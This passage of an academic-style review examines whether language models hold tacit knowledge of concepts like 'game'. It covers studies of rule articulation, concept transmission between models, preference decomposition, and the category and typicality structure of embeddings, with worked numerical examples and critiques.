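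Comparing a model's judgments with people's can show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If someone else can work out a short, accurate rule from the judgments, the model probably just failed to report what it knew. Tacit knowledge is the best explanation only when the judgments are good and every attempt to state their basis fails. This is hard to establish because someone may still find a way to state it.

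Whether a model can state a concept also depends on what counts as stating it. A model that could explain "game" as Wittgenstein suggests, with examples and analogies, would have no gap between what it can apply and what it can state, even if it couldn't give a definition. A fair test therefore measures whether another person or model can apply the concept using the explanation.

### Simple rules that GPT-3 couldn't state

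The clearest case of models stating their rules badly comes from models that are now old. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) did most of the work for *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* by June 2023. They used 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". In one task, a model saw strings of five words or numbers, each labelled "True" or "False", and had to label another string. In a second task, it saw similar examples and had to state the rule.

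A model might label ordinary strings correctly while following a slightly different rule, so Sherburn and colleagues also altered some strings, for example by replacing "bush" with "shrub". They tested each model's explanations of the three rules it had applied best. GPT-3 was about 90% accurate on the altered strings but stated the rule correctly 7% of the time. GPT-4 stated it correctly 72% of the time.

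After further training, GPT-3 applied ten rules with more than 90% accuracy to both ordinary and altered strings, but it didn't state the rule correctly in any of 200 tests. Even after training on correct explanations, it never stated seven of the rules correctly, and its accuracy exceeded 15% on only one.

GPT-3 most likely failed to state the rules because it was bad at reporting them. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the failure, because GPT-3 classified the strings well. The rules were also simple enough to put into words. Even if GPT-3 used a more complicated rule that gave the same answers, the simple rule would still have described its behaviour accurately, and Sherburn and colleagues accepted any accurate description. A model's failure to explain itself is therefore weak evidence of tacit knowledge.

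GPT-4's success is also hard to interpret. The prompt contained the labelled examples, so GPT-4 could have inferred the rule from them, as any reader would, without reporting anything about how it classified the strings. Only evidence from inside a model could show whether its explanation describes what it does.

### Passing a concept from one model to another

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that are much closer to "game". Its 1,270 concepts are criteria for judging jokes, stories, press releases, mathematical writing and other texts. Examples include "active voice", "worldbuilding coherence" and "distinct comic persona". Some of these concepts probably have a family-resemblance structure, although nobody selected them for it. Comic personas, for example, can be distinct in many different ways.

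The method resembles a guessing game. One person points at objects and calls out "red" or "blue" to someone who doesn't speak the language. If the listener can then label new objects the same way, he has worked out the rule well enough to use it. With language models, the procedure is:

1. A transmitter model follows an instruction, such as "label the jokes that end with a surprise".
2. A receiver model sees 30 of the labelled jokes, but not the instruction, and writes an instruction that would produce those labels.
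3. The transmitter follows the receiver's instruction on jokes that the receiver hasn't seen.
4. The researchers compare the resulting labels with the ones the original instruction produces for the same jokes.

Spangher and colleagues compare labels because a receiver can pick up a subject's vocabulary and write an instruction that sounds right but doesn't work. They also developed a way to improve the original instruction, so that bad wording alone wouldn't make a concept seem inexpressible. A search assembles the instruction from short fragments, such as "no filler words", and keeps those that help. It then estimates how much undiscovered fragments might add, partly from how often it finds the same fragments again.

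### The measure on ten jokes

Suppose the original and reconstructed instructions produce these labels for ten new jokes:

| Joke | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Reconstructed instruction | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The labels match on eight jokes. Spangher and colleagues measure the match with mutual information, which is the average of the pointwise mutual information used earlier for words and contexts:

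I(m; m′) = Σ P(a, b) · log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

In this formula, m is the set of original labels, m′ is the set of new ones, and the sum covers every combination of an original label a and a new label b. Half the jokes get a "yes" under each instruction, so by chance each combination would occur for 25% of the jokes. Both labels are "yes" for 40% of the jokes and both are "no" for another 40%, and each of these combinations contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25), or 0.27. Each of the two kinds of mismatch occurs for 10% of the jokes and contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25), or −0.13. The total is 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

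Agreement can mislead when one label is rare. If only one joke in ten ended with a surprise, an instruction that always produced "no" would match nine of the ten labels but score 0 bits of mutual information. Even a perfect reconstruction would score only 0.47 bits, because such uneven labels contain less information. Mutual information also doesn't detect reversed labels, so reversing all the new labels in the table would still give 0.28 bits. Spangher and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items, which would fall from 80% to 20% after that reversal.

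The real scores were much lower than in this example. In a detailed test of 449 concepts, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as both transmitter and receiver, the average was 0.043 bits. With evenly split labels, that would correspond to about 62% agreement, compared with 50% from guessing. The average was low partly because the model labelled every new text "no" for 121 of the concepts, so those labels contained no information to recover.

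The measure uses no human labels, so a high score wouldn't show that the models share people's concept. If the transmitter labelled long jokes "surprising" and the receiver inferred that the label depended on length, they would score well. Spangher and colleagues checked the measure against labels derived from people's comments. Instructions that scored higher than others for the same concept also tended to produce more accurate labels, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.50 in six fields. But they found no clear relation across concepts, so a higher score for one concept doesn't show that the model understands it better than another.

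### How the 1,270 concepts divide

To estimate what stronger models might manage, Spangher and colleagues used 14 open models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters. They gave each model a capability score, z, based on 240 judgements that a program could check. For each concept, they plotted the models' results against z and fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling L:

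y = L / (1 + e^(−k(z − z₀)))

Here k sets the steepness of the curve and z₀ its midpoint. The threshold for success was how well the three most capable models did on simple rules, such as "contains at least one question mark".

| Pattern | Concepts | Typical result for the strongest models | Over-represented kind of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, but not clearly below the threshold | 321 | 0.75 | Local patterns, such as a setup and punchline |
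| Still rising | 884 | 0.68 | Whole-text structure, such as a coherent invented world |
| Levels off below the threshold | 65 | 0.52 | Identity and social groups, such as parody of a particular voice |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that models can already transmit the 321 concepts and that stronger models might transmit the 884. They also conclude that there is a limit to transmitting the 65, which they link to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. But only about 15 of the 65 (23%) concern identity and social groups, compared with 6% of the other concepts.

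A bigger problem is that y measures agreement between models and isn't the reconstruction score, since no receiver reconstructs anything. An appendix defines y as how closely a model's labels match the consensus of the other models when all of them have the concept's definition, with a correction for inconsistent labelling. A concept's y therefore levels off when models keep disagreeing about how to apply the definition, whether or not one model could explain its own labels to another.

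The 65 concepts look fairly ordinary on the reconstruction test. With Llama 3.3 70B, they averaged 0.076 bits, while 65 comparison concepts from the other two groups averaged 0.078. With Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the figures were 0.034 and 0.044. So the counts of 321, 884 and 65 are better evidence about whether models agree in applying concepts than about whether they can state them.

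### Testing the extrapolation

It is hard to predict a ceiling from models that haven't reached it. Suppose models with capability scores of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 get 0.40, 0.52, 0.62 and 0.68 on some concept. A straight line fits all four to within 0.02, and so does an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 0.75. The typical measurement error in the study was 0.025, so we couldn't confidently choose between them. But at a capability score of 4.8, the line gives 1.12, which is more than perfect agreement, while the curve gives 0.75. The threshold for humour was 0.79, which a stronger model will pass if the line is right but no model ever will if the curve is right.

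Spangher and colleagues tested their fits by leaving out the most capable model for each concept and predicting its result. The median error was 0.062, or about 9% of the correct value, but the predictions were too high for 72% of the concepts. Using the S-shaped curve for every concept, including those that still seemed to be rising, reduced the error to 0.051. Some of the 884 "rising" concepts may therefore be closer to levelling off than their label suggests. For almost all of them, the data can't identify a ceiling, so "still rising" mostly means that the strongest of the 14 models hadn't reached one.

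The count of 65 concepts below the threshold depends on how the researchers space the models along the capability scale. An alternative scale, built from the same 240 judgements, ranks the models almost identically but puts only 12 concepts below the threshold. Spacing the models equally in order of capability puts 273 there. It is also unclear which concepts belong in the group. When Spangher and colleagues split the texts into two halves and analysed each separately, only 15 of the 65 concepts levelled off below the threshold in both.

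The threshold varies from 0.36 for patents to 0.79 for humour, and is highest in the four fields that contain all 65 concepts. A concept with a ceiling clearly below 0.70 but above 0.63 would fail in humour and pass in press releases.

The most direct test used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model with a capability score of 4.8, compared with about 2.6 for the best of the 14 models. None of the 65 concepts rose above the threshold, as the extrapolation predicted. But only one of the 65 comparison concepts rose above it, although these came from the groups that models could supposedly transmit already or soon would. On simple rules, where a program supplies the right answers, GPT-5.6 was more accurate than the best of the 14 models but agreed less with their consensus than the top three did. A model can evidently score lower on this measure for being right when the others are wrong, so we can't use it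 to predict what much stronger models will manage.

### Why the 65 concepts might level off

If people agree on when a concept applies, it isn't hopelessly subjective. Spangher and colleagues used a language-model agent to search for published studies and found agreement figures for 37 of the 65 concepts. People agreed moderately or highly on 28 of these (76%). For example, annotators agreed well about whom a dark-humour meme was targeting (κ = 0.72) but poorly about whether a joke's premise was original (κ = 0.19). The search also found studies for 679 other concepts, but people agreed poorly on 53% of those, so models and people have trouble with different concepts.

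The high figures came from trained coders using a fixed codebook, so the coders had learned at least part of the concept from words, perhaps with the help of background knowledge that the models lack. The figures therefore don't show that people's knowledge of these concepts is tacit. The studies also used other material, such as memes and television scenes.

If the models' knowledge were tacit, examples might convey what a definition can't. Spangher and colleagues added four labelled texts to the definitions of 449 concepts, including the 65. On average, this raised the reconstruction score by only 0.006 bits for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-14B, and slightly lowered it for several other models. The improvement exceeded the noise for 43 concepts with Llama and 42 with Qwen, but only four concepts were in both groups, about as many as expected by chance.

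Letting the receiver pass on examples instead of writing a rule didn't help either. For the 65 concepts with Llama, four examples scored 0.047 bits and a written rule scored 0.076. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the examples' labels, the score was still 0.045, so the model made almost no use of the labels. This weakens the test, because examples can hardly convey a concept to a model that ignores which are positive and which are negative.

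Spangher and colleagues suspect that the models lack the relevant knowledge. Showing the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help, and training after the text-prediction stage improved results much less for the 65 concepts than for the others. But the humour concepts had been tested on short jokes from Reddit, and a single joke can't show a persona that a comedian maintains across many pieces. When the researchers used longer published pieces instead, Llama's scores rose by 0.070 bits for the humour concepts among the 65, and by only 0.010 for comparison concepts. The short texts may therefore have lacked some of the information the models needed. Another possible explanation is that the definitions don't specify whose point of view to use when labelling, which matters for a concept like offensive humour.

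None of the paper's experiments directly tests whether knowledge is tacit, a limitation acknowledged in an appendix. To show that knowledge is tacit in the strong sense, researchers would have to show that no message of any length could convey it.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

A different way to look for unstated knowledge is to compare a model that learns directly from people's choices with one that may use only stated criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this with 2.8 million texts and 317 million real judgements, such as votes for jokes, the acceptance of academic papers and literary prizes. The data cover seven fields and 42 prediction tasks. They divide the preference for a text X as follows:

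P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is the part a program can check, such as whether an experiment's results can be reproduced. A is the part that needs a language model to apply a written criterion, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. T is the remaining shared preference, perhaps for elegant presentation, and ε is noise and personal taste.

They train three models for each task. The first uses only the results of programs, the second also uses scores on written criteria, and the third also reads the texts. If their accuracies were 62%, 74% and 80%, the verifiability gap would be 12 percentage points and the articulability gap would be 6. Of the two gaps, the articulability gap corresponds to T.

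Spangher and colleagues found both gaps in every field. Stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They also describe humour as highly articulable, which is hard to reconcile with its place in the lower group. The gap tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in judging (correlation 0.46).

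A gap could appear just because nobody had thought of the right criteria. The researchers used four automatic methods to propose criteria and then estimated the value of those still undiscovered. If the latest round of the search improved accuracy by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the estimate is

G · μ / (1 − μ)

plus an allowance for rare but valuable criteria. This is what further rounds would add in total if each contributed μ times as much as the one before. For example, if the latest round added 2 percentage points and 20% of its proposals were new, further rounds would add about 0.5. An articulability gap of 6 points would then be too large to blame on undiscovered criteria, unless the search methods were systematically blind to some kind of criterion.

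Spangher and colleagues call the remainder a gap and say they don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They have tried to rule out other explanations, including cues such as the time of day when someone posted a joke, but that doesn't establish what the remainder is. The judging model might also misapply a good criterion, in which case a better judge could close the gap with no change to the criterion's wording.

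The study is also about which texts people prefer, whereas the question about "game" is which things belong to a category. But it does show that a large set of examples can teach a model something that the best available list of criteria leaves out. The examples that barely helped in *Articulation Upper Bounds* were a handful of texts in a prompt, whereas here the models were trained, usually on thousands of texts. A model may therefore learn a concept well from examples, even if giving examples is a poor way for one model to explain a concept to another.

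### Why the rules might run out

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that rules and expert knowledge are mismatched in principle, because rules are discrete and the knowledge is continuous. Cheng rejects the explanation that a list of criteria always leaves something out because there are too many conditions to write down. If that were the reason, people could write down nearly all of the knowledge given enough time and paper.

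Cheng's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and how far the blade has gone in, and the best force depends on the angle. Cheng argues that no set of if-then rules can capture variables that depend on one another in this way. He also gives an example close to family resemblance. No simple geometric term exactly describes a watermelon's shape, but people easily see that it is more like a cantaloupe than a banana. He regards embeddings as an engineering version of this ability to compare things without defining them.

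Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that human-readable rules could completely describe what a language model does.
2. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human experts.
3. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. Therefore no such set of rules exists.

The third step is the weak one. The expert systems people built were weaker than today's language models, but that doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be. And even if no rules described everything a model does, it wouldn't follow that its valuable abilities are exactly the ones rules can't describe, since arithmetic is valuable and people can write down its rules.

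The argument from continuity has a similar problem. Suppose activities vary continuously from 0 to 1 in skill and amusement, and count as games if the two scores add up to more than 1. Ten if-then rules could approximate this, each covering a tenth of the skill range and setting a cutoff for amusement. If activities were spread evenly over both ranges, the ten rules would misclassify 2.5% of them, and a hundred such rules would misclassify 0.25%. More features would require many more rules, which supports Cheng's view that if-then rules are a clumsy way to describe such concepts. But "add the two scores and see if the total exceeds 1" is also a rule, and it describes the boundary exactly.

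A written description can also handle variables that depend on one another. If the best angle is 10 plus half the force, and the best force is 4 plus half the angle, then the angle must be 16 and the force 12. A language model is a finite list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, so a discrete description of everything it does already exists. Nobody could understand the model by reading this description, because it is too long and complicated, but that reason is much closer to the explanation Cheng rejects. He also concedes that a thick enough manual could, in theory, describe anything, and that discrete descriptions can come ever closer to a continuous process.

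Wittgenstein would probably object to both explanations, since both treat the lack of a definition as a failure to describe something exact. If speakers have never drawn a boundary around games, any rule with a sharp boundary misdescribes the concept, however long the rule is. A rule that gave probabilities, as the exemplar model does, would avoid this problem, but most speakers couldn't state one.

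Researchers could test the two explanations by varying the length of a description. One model would describe what counts as a game in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words. A second model, which recognised the activities but could not tell that the description was about games, would use each version to label a large set of them. If its agreement with people kept improving as the description got longer, that would suggest there were just many conditions to list. If agreement levelled off well below the level at which people agree with one another, a mismatch in principle would become more plausible, provided the second model could follow a long description of an ordinary rule. In *Articulation Upper Bounds*, Spangher and colleagues found no relation between the length of a receiver's rule and how well it worked, but they compared rules for different concepts rather than descriptions of different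 lengths for the same concept.

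## How categories are arranged in models' embeddings

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for categories in its embeddings, without asking the model to label, rate or explain anything. They can check whether the embeddings of "chair" and "table" are closer to each other than to those of birds, and whether "robin" is closer than "penguin" to the center of the bird embeddings.

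### Clusters that match people's categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined how categories are arranged in the embeddings of more than 40 models. It used three classic sets of ratings, which Rosch published in 1973 and 1975 and McCloskey and Glucksberg in 1978. Together these cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and didn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings outsiders can't inspect.

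Shani and colleagues tested both the static embedding that serves as the network's input for a word and the contextual embeddings from later layers, which they obtained by putting each word into the sentence "This is a ...". They then grouped the embeddings using k-means, an algorithm that starts with K centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They set K to the number of human categories but didn't give the algorithm the categories themselves.

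To compare the groups with people's categories, Shani and colleagues used adjusted mutual information (AMI). It corrects mutual information for chance much as Cohen's kappa corrects simple agreement:

AMI = (I − Iₑ) / (Iₘₐₓ − Iₑ)

Here I is the mutual information between the groups and the categories, Iₑ is the amount expected from random groups of the same sizes, and Iₘₐₓ is the amount for a perfect match. Suppose people put robin with sparrow and chair with table. An algorithm that forms two pairs could put robin with any of the other three words. Putting it with sparrow gives an I of 1 bit, and the other two options give 0, so Iₑ is 1/3 bit. The correct grouping has an AMI of 1, and a wrong one has an AMI of −0.5.

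A typical model's best layer had an AMI of about 0.55, well above chance, and BERT reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. Word2vec and GloVe did about as well as many recent models. Shani and colleagues put the average for static embeddings at about 0.45. However, an appendix lists much lower static scores, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT and below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the best-layer figure is safer to rely on.

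These scores show that models separate birds from furniture without being told to, but this is only the most basic test of competence.

Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 copies saved during training. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and then improved slowly. They report that the model reached 80% of its final score in the first 10% of training, although 100,000 of the 557,000 steps is about 18%. Later in training, the layer that best matched people's categories moved from about the 29th to the 23rd. Broad categories evidently form early in training, but a tenth of the training text is about 250 billion tokens, whereas the small networks that Huebner and Willits trained on speech to children developed some category structure from five million words.

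### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues' most striking claim is that models compress categories aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. They base it on a score that is lower for better groupings:

L = [log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + β · (1/n) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē_c‖²

The part in square brackets is complexity, the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is. It depends only on the number of items, n, and the size of each group, n_c. The other part is distortion, the average squared distance between an item's embedding, eᵢ, and the centre of its group, ē_c. The weight β was 1.

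For example, if each embedding were a single number, robin might be 0, sparrow 1, penguin 4 and salmon 5. Penguin would be close to salmon, perhaps because writers often mention both in connection with the sea.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Each on its own | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / salmon | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
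| Robin, sparrow / penguin, salmon | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

K-means produces the last grouping, which scores much better than the correct one. Shani and colleagues likewise found that with real embeddings, the k-means groups always scored better than the human categories.

This doesn't show that models and people make different trade-offs. K-means reduces distortion, and Shani and colleagues measured the distortion of both groupings in the model's embeddings, so the human categories were almost certain to do worse. They would probably also do worse if the embeddings came from people's own judgements of similarity, because people don't choose categories to minimise squared distances. The k-means groups also came from the clustering algorithm, not from a model's answers about categories. A model with the embeddings above might still answer correctly that a penguin is a bird.

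The score also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we halve all the distances in the example, putting all four animals in one group then scores the same as splitting them into the two pairs (1.06), even though their relative positions haven't changed.

### Typicality in the embeddings

Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between each item's embedding and the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared these cosines with people's typicality ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlations for some of the static embeddings. For CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, they used only the text half.

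| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, text half | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Most of the other models had correlations below 0.2. Contextual embeddings from the layer with the best clusters usually did even worse. For example, BERT's correlation with the 1975 ratings fell to 0.15. Shani and colleagues conclude that models learn the boundaries of categories but not their internal structure.

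The results also suggest that encoders, which see the text on both sides of a word, represent categories better than decoders, which predict the next word. For typicality, the evidence comes from only a few models. BERT and RoBERTa are both encoders of about the same size, yet RoBERTa's embeddings showed no relation to typicality.

### Is the category's name a fair measure?

A low correlation could mean that a model hasn't learned which birds are typical. It could also mean that the cosine with "bird" is a poor measure of typicality, and there are good reasons to suspect that it is.

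It isn't entirely clear what the correlations measure, because the captions to the full results describe similarity to the centre of a group of items, not to the category's name. The significance levels also suggest that each correlation pools all the categories in a dataset. For the 1975 ratings, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level falls between correlations of 0.082 and 0.084, as expected for about 550 items. Pooling can hide good agreement within each category, as in the earlier example of birds and tools.

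A category's name is also an odd thing to compare its members with, because people use the two in different kinds of sentence. For example, they write about sitting on a chair but ordering furniture. *Instantiation* (2018) examined embeddings of named individuals, such as Marie Curie, and of words for their categories, such as "scientist". The average similarity between an individual and the category word was 0.16, lower than the 0.22 between two individuals in the same category. The sentence Shani and colleagues used for contextual embeddings adds to the problem, because "This is a furniture" is ungrammatical.

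One alternative is to test whether a category's name can be replaced with one of its members in a sentence. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) makes this replacement and measures either the probability BERT assigns to the new word or how much the sentence's embedding changes. For example, "robin" fits well in place of "bird" in "a bird sang in the hedge", but "penguin" doesn't. Unlike comparing two isolated words, this method uses the context of the sentence.

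Another approach is to average the members' embeddings and measure each item's similarity to that centre, as the prototype account would. In *Instantiation*, the average of the individuals was closer to the category word (0.29) than a single individual was. Vemuri and colleagues used centres to estimate typicality, one category at a time, and got average correlations of up to 0.43. That is higher than most of the figures above, but their study used different models and production norms, so the measure may not be the only reason.

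Comparing each object's vector with the centre of its category won't give a correlation with typicality ratings close to 1, even when the embeddings are good. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) built vectors for 1,854 objects from human judgements instead of text, and the median correlation was 0.55. The people who made those judgements knew their own categories, so a correlation well below 1 doesn't show that embeddings have missed the structure of a category. Word2vec's 0.35 to 0.44 looks respectable by comparison, although the ratings and methods differ.

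Part of the problem is that cosine similarity weights every direction in the embedding equally, whereas the prototype and exemplar formulas weight each feature by its relevance to the category. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, the first reflecting how a creature lives and the second how common its name is. The centre of the birds is at (1, 0), robin is at (0.9, 0.8) and penguin is at (0.4, 0.1). If we add up the differences, penguin is 0.7 from the centre and robin is 0.9, so penguin seems the more typical bird. If we count the second number only a quarter as much, robin is at 0.3 and penguin at about 0.63, so robin seems more typical. The embedding already contained the information about typicality, but the difference in how common the names are obscured it.

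Researchers can learn suitable weights by training a probe, a small program that predicts a property from embeddings. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to find directions for attributes of things like animals and food. It then counted one concept as a kind of another if the first scored highly on the second's attributes. This method recovered WordNet's categories better than using directions found by averaging, with F1 scores of up to 77 out of 100. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the true cases and few false ones. So models' embeddings contain category information that averaging misses.

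However, that test measured membership, not typicality, and a probe can learn things that the model never uses. A probe for typicality would have to learn from some categories and predict the ratings in others, because otherwise it might memorise which birds people rate as typical.

### Why answers agree with people better than embeddings do

GPT-4o-mini's typicality ratings correlated with English production norms at 0.69, far above any value in the table. Using a closed chatbot, explaining typicality in the prompt, and calculating correlations within each category could all contribute to this gap. The chatbot may also have seen the published norms.

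But an older comparison shows a gap even with GPT-2, which isn't a chatbot and was given no explanation of typicality. Misra and colleagues tested small models on Rosch's 1975 ratings, measuring typicality by the probability of the category word, and also pooled the categories. Their transformers, which included GPT-2, reached at least 0.24. In Shani and colleagues' study, the static embeddings of GPT-2 Medium reached 0.06 on almost the same ratings.

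This is probably because a static embedding is only the starting point of a model's calculation. It must allow later layers to tell "penguin" from other words and retrieve what the model knows about penguins, but it doesn't have to contain all that knowledge. Processing the sentence "This is a penguin" hardly requires later layers to work out how typical a bird a penguin is. When asked about typicality, the model can draw on facts about flying, size and habitat that it would not otherwise have used. Context also determines which meaning of a word is relevant. The words in Shani and colleagues' datasets have an average of 3.5 senses each in WordNet, and "This is a saw" doesn't show whether the saw is a tool or a proverb.

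If this is right, a model can accurately rate how typical different birds are without arranging them by typicality in advance. People may do the same. In Nosofsky's exemplar model, people compute typicality from remembered examples when asked, rather than storing it. A weak typicality gradient in the embeddings is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept.

A fair test would use one open chatbot and one set of items, including some that no published norms cover. Researchers could collect the chatbot's typicality ratings, the cosine similarity between each item's embedding and the category's centre, and the predictions of a probe trained on other categories. They could then compare all three with people's ratings, separately for each category. If the probe matched the chatbot's ratings and the cosines didn't, the embeddings would contain information about typicality that the cosines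 miss. If neither closely matched the chatbot's ratings, the model would probably be working out typicality only when asked.

### Categories as corners, hierarchy as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, ask what shape a category would have if a model represented it perfectly. They look at the last step of a language model's calculation, in which it compares a vector ℓ for the text so far with a vector g(y) for each possible next token y:

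P(y) = exp(ℓ·g(y)) / Σ exp(ℓ·g(y′))

Suppose adding a vector v to ℓ makes the model more likely to continue with the name of an animal. For v to represent "animal" and nothing else, Park and colleagues require that adding it leaves narrower choices alone. It shouldn't make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", for instance. But adding v multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

exp(v·g(dog) − v·g(cat))

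This equals 1 only if v·g(dog) and v·g(cat) are equal. The same reasoning applies to any two animals, so all animals must have the same product with v. In the words of Park and colleagues, "cat" is "exactly as much" an animal as "dog". They also show that, with a suitable choice of origin, the product is zero for everything that isn't an animal.

The theory also gives each category a vector with a definite length as well as a direction, so a set of alternatives forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. Mammal, bird, reptile and fish would be the four corners of a tetrahedron. In the theory, subtracting a broader category's vector from a narrower one's leaves a vector at right angles to the broader one. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1, 0), the difference is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with "animal" is zero. Park and colleagues estimated vectors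 for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3, and found that the arrangement largely agreed with the theory.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both results are trivial in spaces with so many dimensions and may therefore reveal little about the models. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in such a space is typically only about 0.02, so almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Four points that don't lie in one plane always form a tetrahedron. The paper also reports polytopes for animal categories even with random, untrained token vectors.

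In his reply, Park describes additional controls. When his team paired each category with a random "parent", the right angles disappeared, so high dimensions alone don't explain them. Shuffling the tokens' vectors preserved the right angles as long as the broader category's words included the narrower category's. Even a meaningless set such as dog, sandwich and running is then at right angles to a larger set that contains it. When the team instead estimated the two categories' vectors from separate words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is a good answer about hierarchy. On the polytopes, Park defends the definition of a category's vector but doesn't claim that the shape itself is surprising.

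Nava and Wyart give a simpler explanation of the hierarchy. In the real text they analysed, the association between two words falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. In their example of plants and animals, the fitted curve is

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

so each extra step reduces the association to about 29% of its previous value. They show that such a pattern is enough to produce approximate right angles, so the model doesn't need a special mechanism for representing kinds of things.

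### Does this shape fit a family-resemblance concept?

If every bird's vector had exactly the same product with the vector for "bird", and every other vector had a product of zero, that product would give the model a necessary and sufficient condition for being a bird. This would be a hidden rule in the sense used earlier, though nobody could read it as a sentence.

Embeddings could still encode typicality even though this direction is not graded. A penguin is fully a bird, so it should have the same value for membership as a robin. Their difference in typicality could lie in other directions.

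The theory has no place for borderline cases such as bookends, which should fall somewhere between the value for furniture and zero. Park and colleagues define a category as a set of words, and a word is either in a set or not. They therefore assumed the sharp boundary rather than discovering it in the models. WordNet, which they used to find the members, also has no degrees of membership.

The requirement about narrower choices may also be wrong for a concept like "game". If a model classifies by similarity, making it more likely to mention a game might well favour tennis over patience. Suppose tennis has a product of 1 with the vector for "game" and patience has 0.7. Adding the vector twice would multiply the odds of "tennis" against "patience" by e^0.6, or about 1.8. That vector wouldn't represent "game" on Park and colleagues' definition, but someone who thinks games have a family resemblance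 could say it represented the concept correctly.

Park acknowledges that in real models the tokens are "slightly dispersed" around the corners. This scatter may be uninformative noise, but if penguins and bookends are consistently further from their corners than robins and chairs, it would be the graded structure that the theory leaves out. Researchers could check this by taking the product of each word's vector and the category vector, then comparing the results with human typicality ratings and with the share of people who say the item is a member of the category.

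Nava and Wyart's account has the same gap, because in their model the association between two words depends only on their distance in WordNet. A robin and a penguin at the same distance from "bird" should therefore be equally associated with it. They put everything else into a "fluctuation term" and set it aside, including any tendency for writers to mention birds more often with robins than with penguins. This simplification is sensible for an account of hierarchy, but because of it, we can infer little from a regular geometry about whether categories have blurred edges.

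### A category that people dispute

Hate speech is closer to "game" than most of the categories in these studies are, because people disagree about which cases it covers. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared it with clearer categories in two language models, BERT and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They took 100 sentences from each category and averaged the final-layer embeddings of each sentence's tokens. They divided the distance between two categories by the average distance within a category, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

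| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science / Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security / theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech / other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Two groups can have the same centre but different shapes, so Ponde and colleagues also compared how the embeddings spread out. The academic pairs differed far more than would be expected by chance. For hate speech, the difference was about a third as large, and only GPT-OSS-20B's was statistically significant (p = 0.025, against 0.130 for BERT). Starting each sentence with an instruction to classify the text as hate speech slightly reduced the difference in both models, perhaps because the shared words made all the embeddings more alike.

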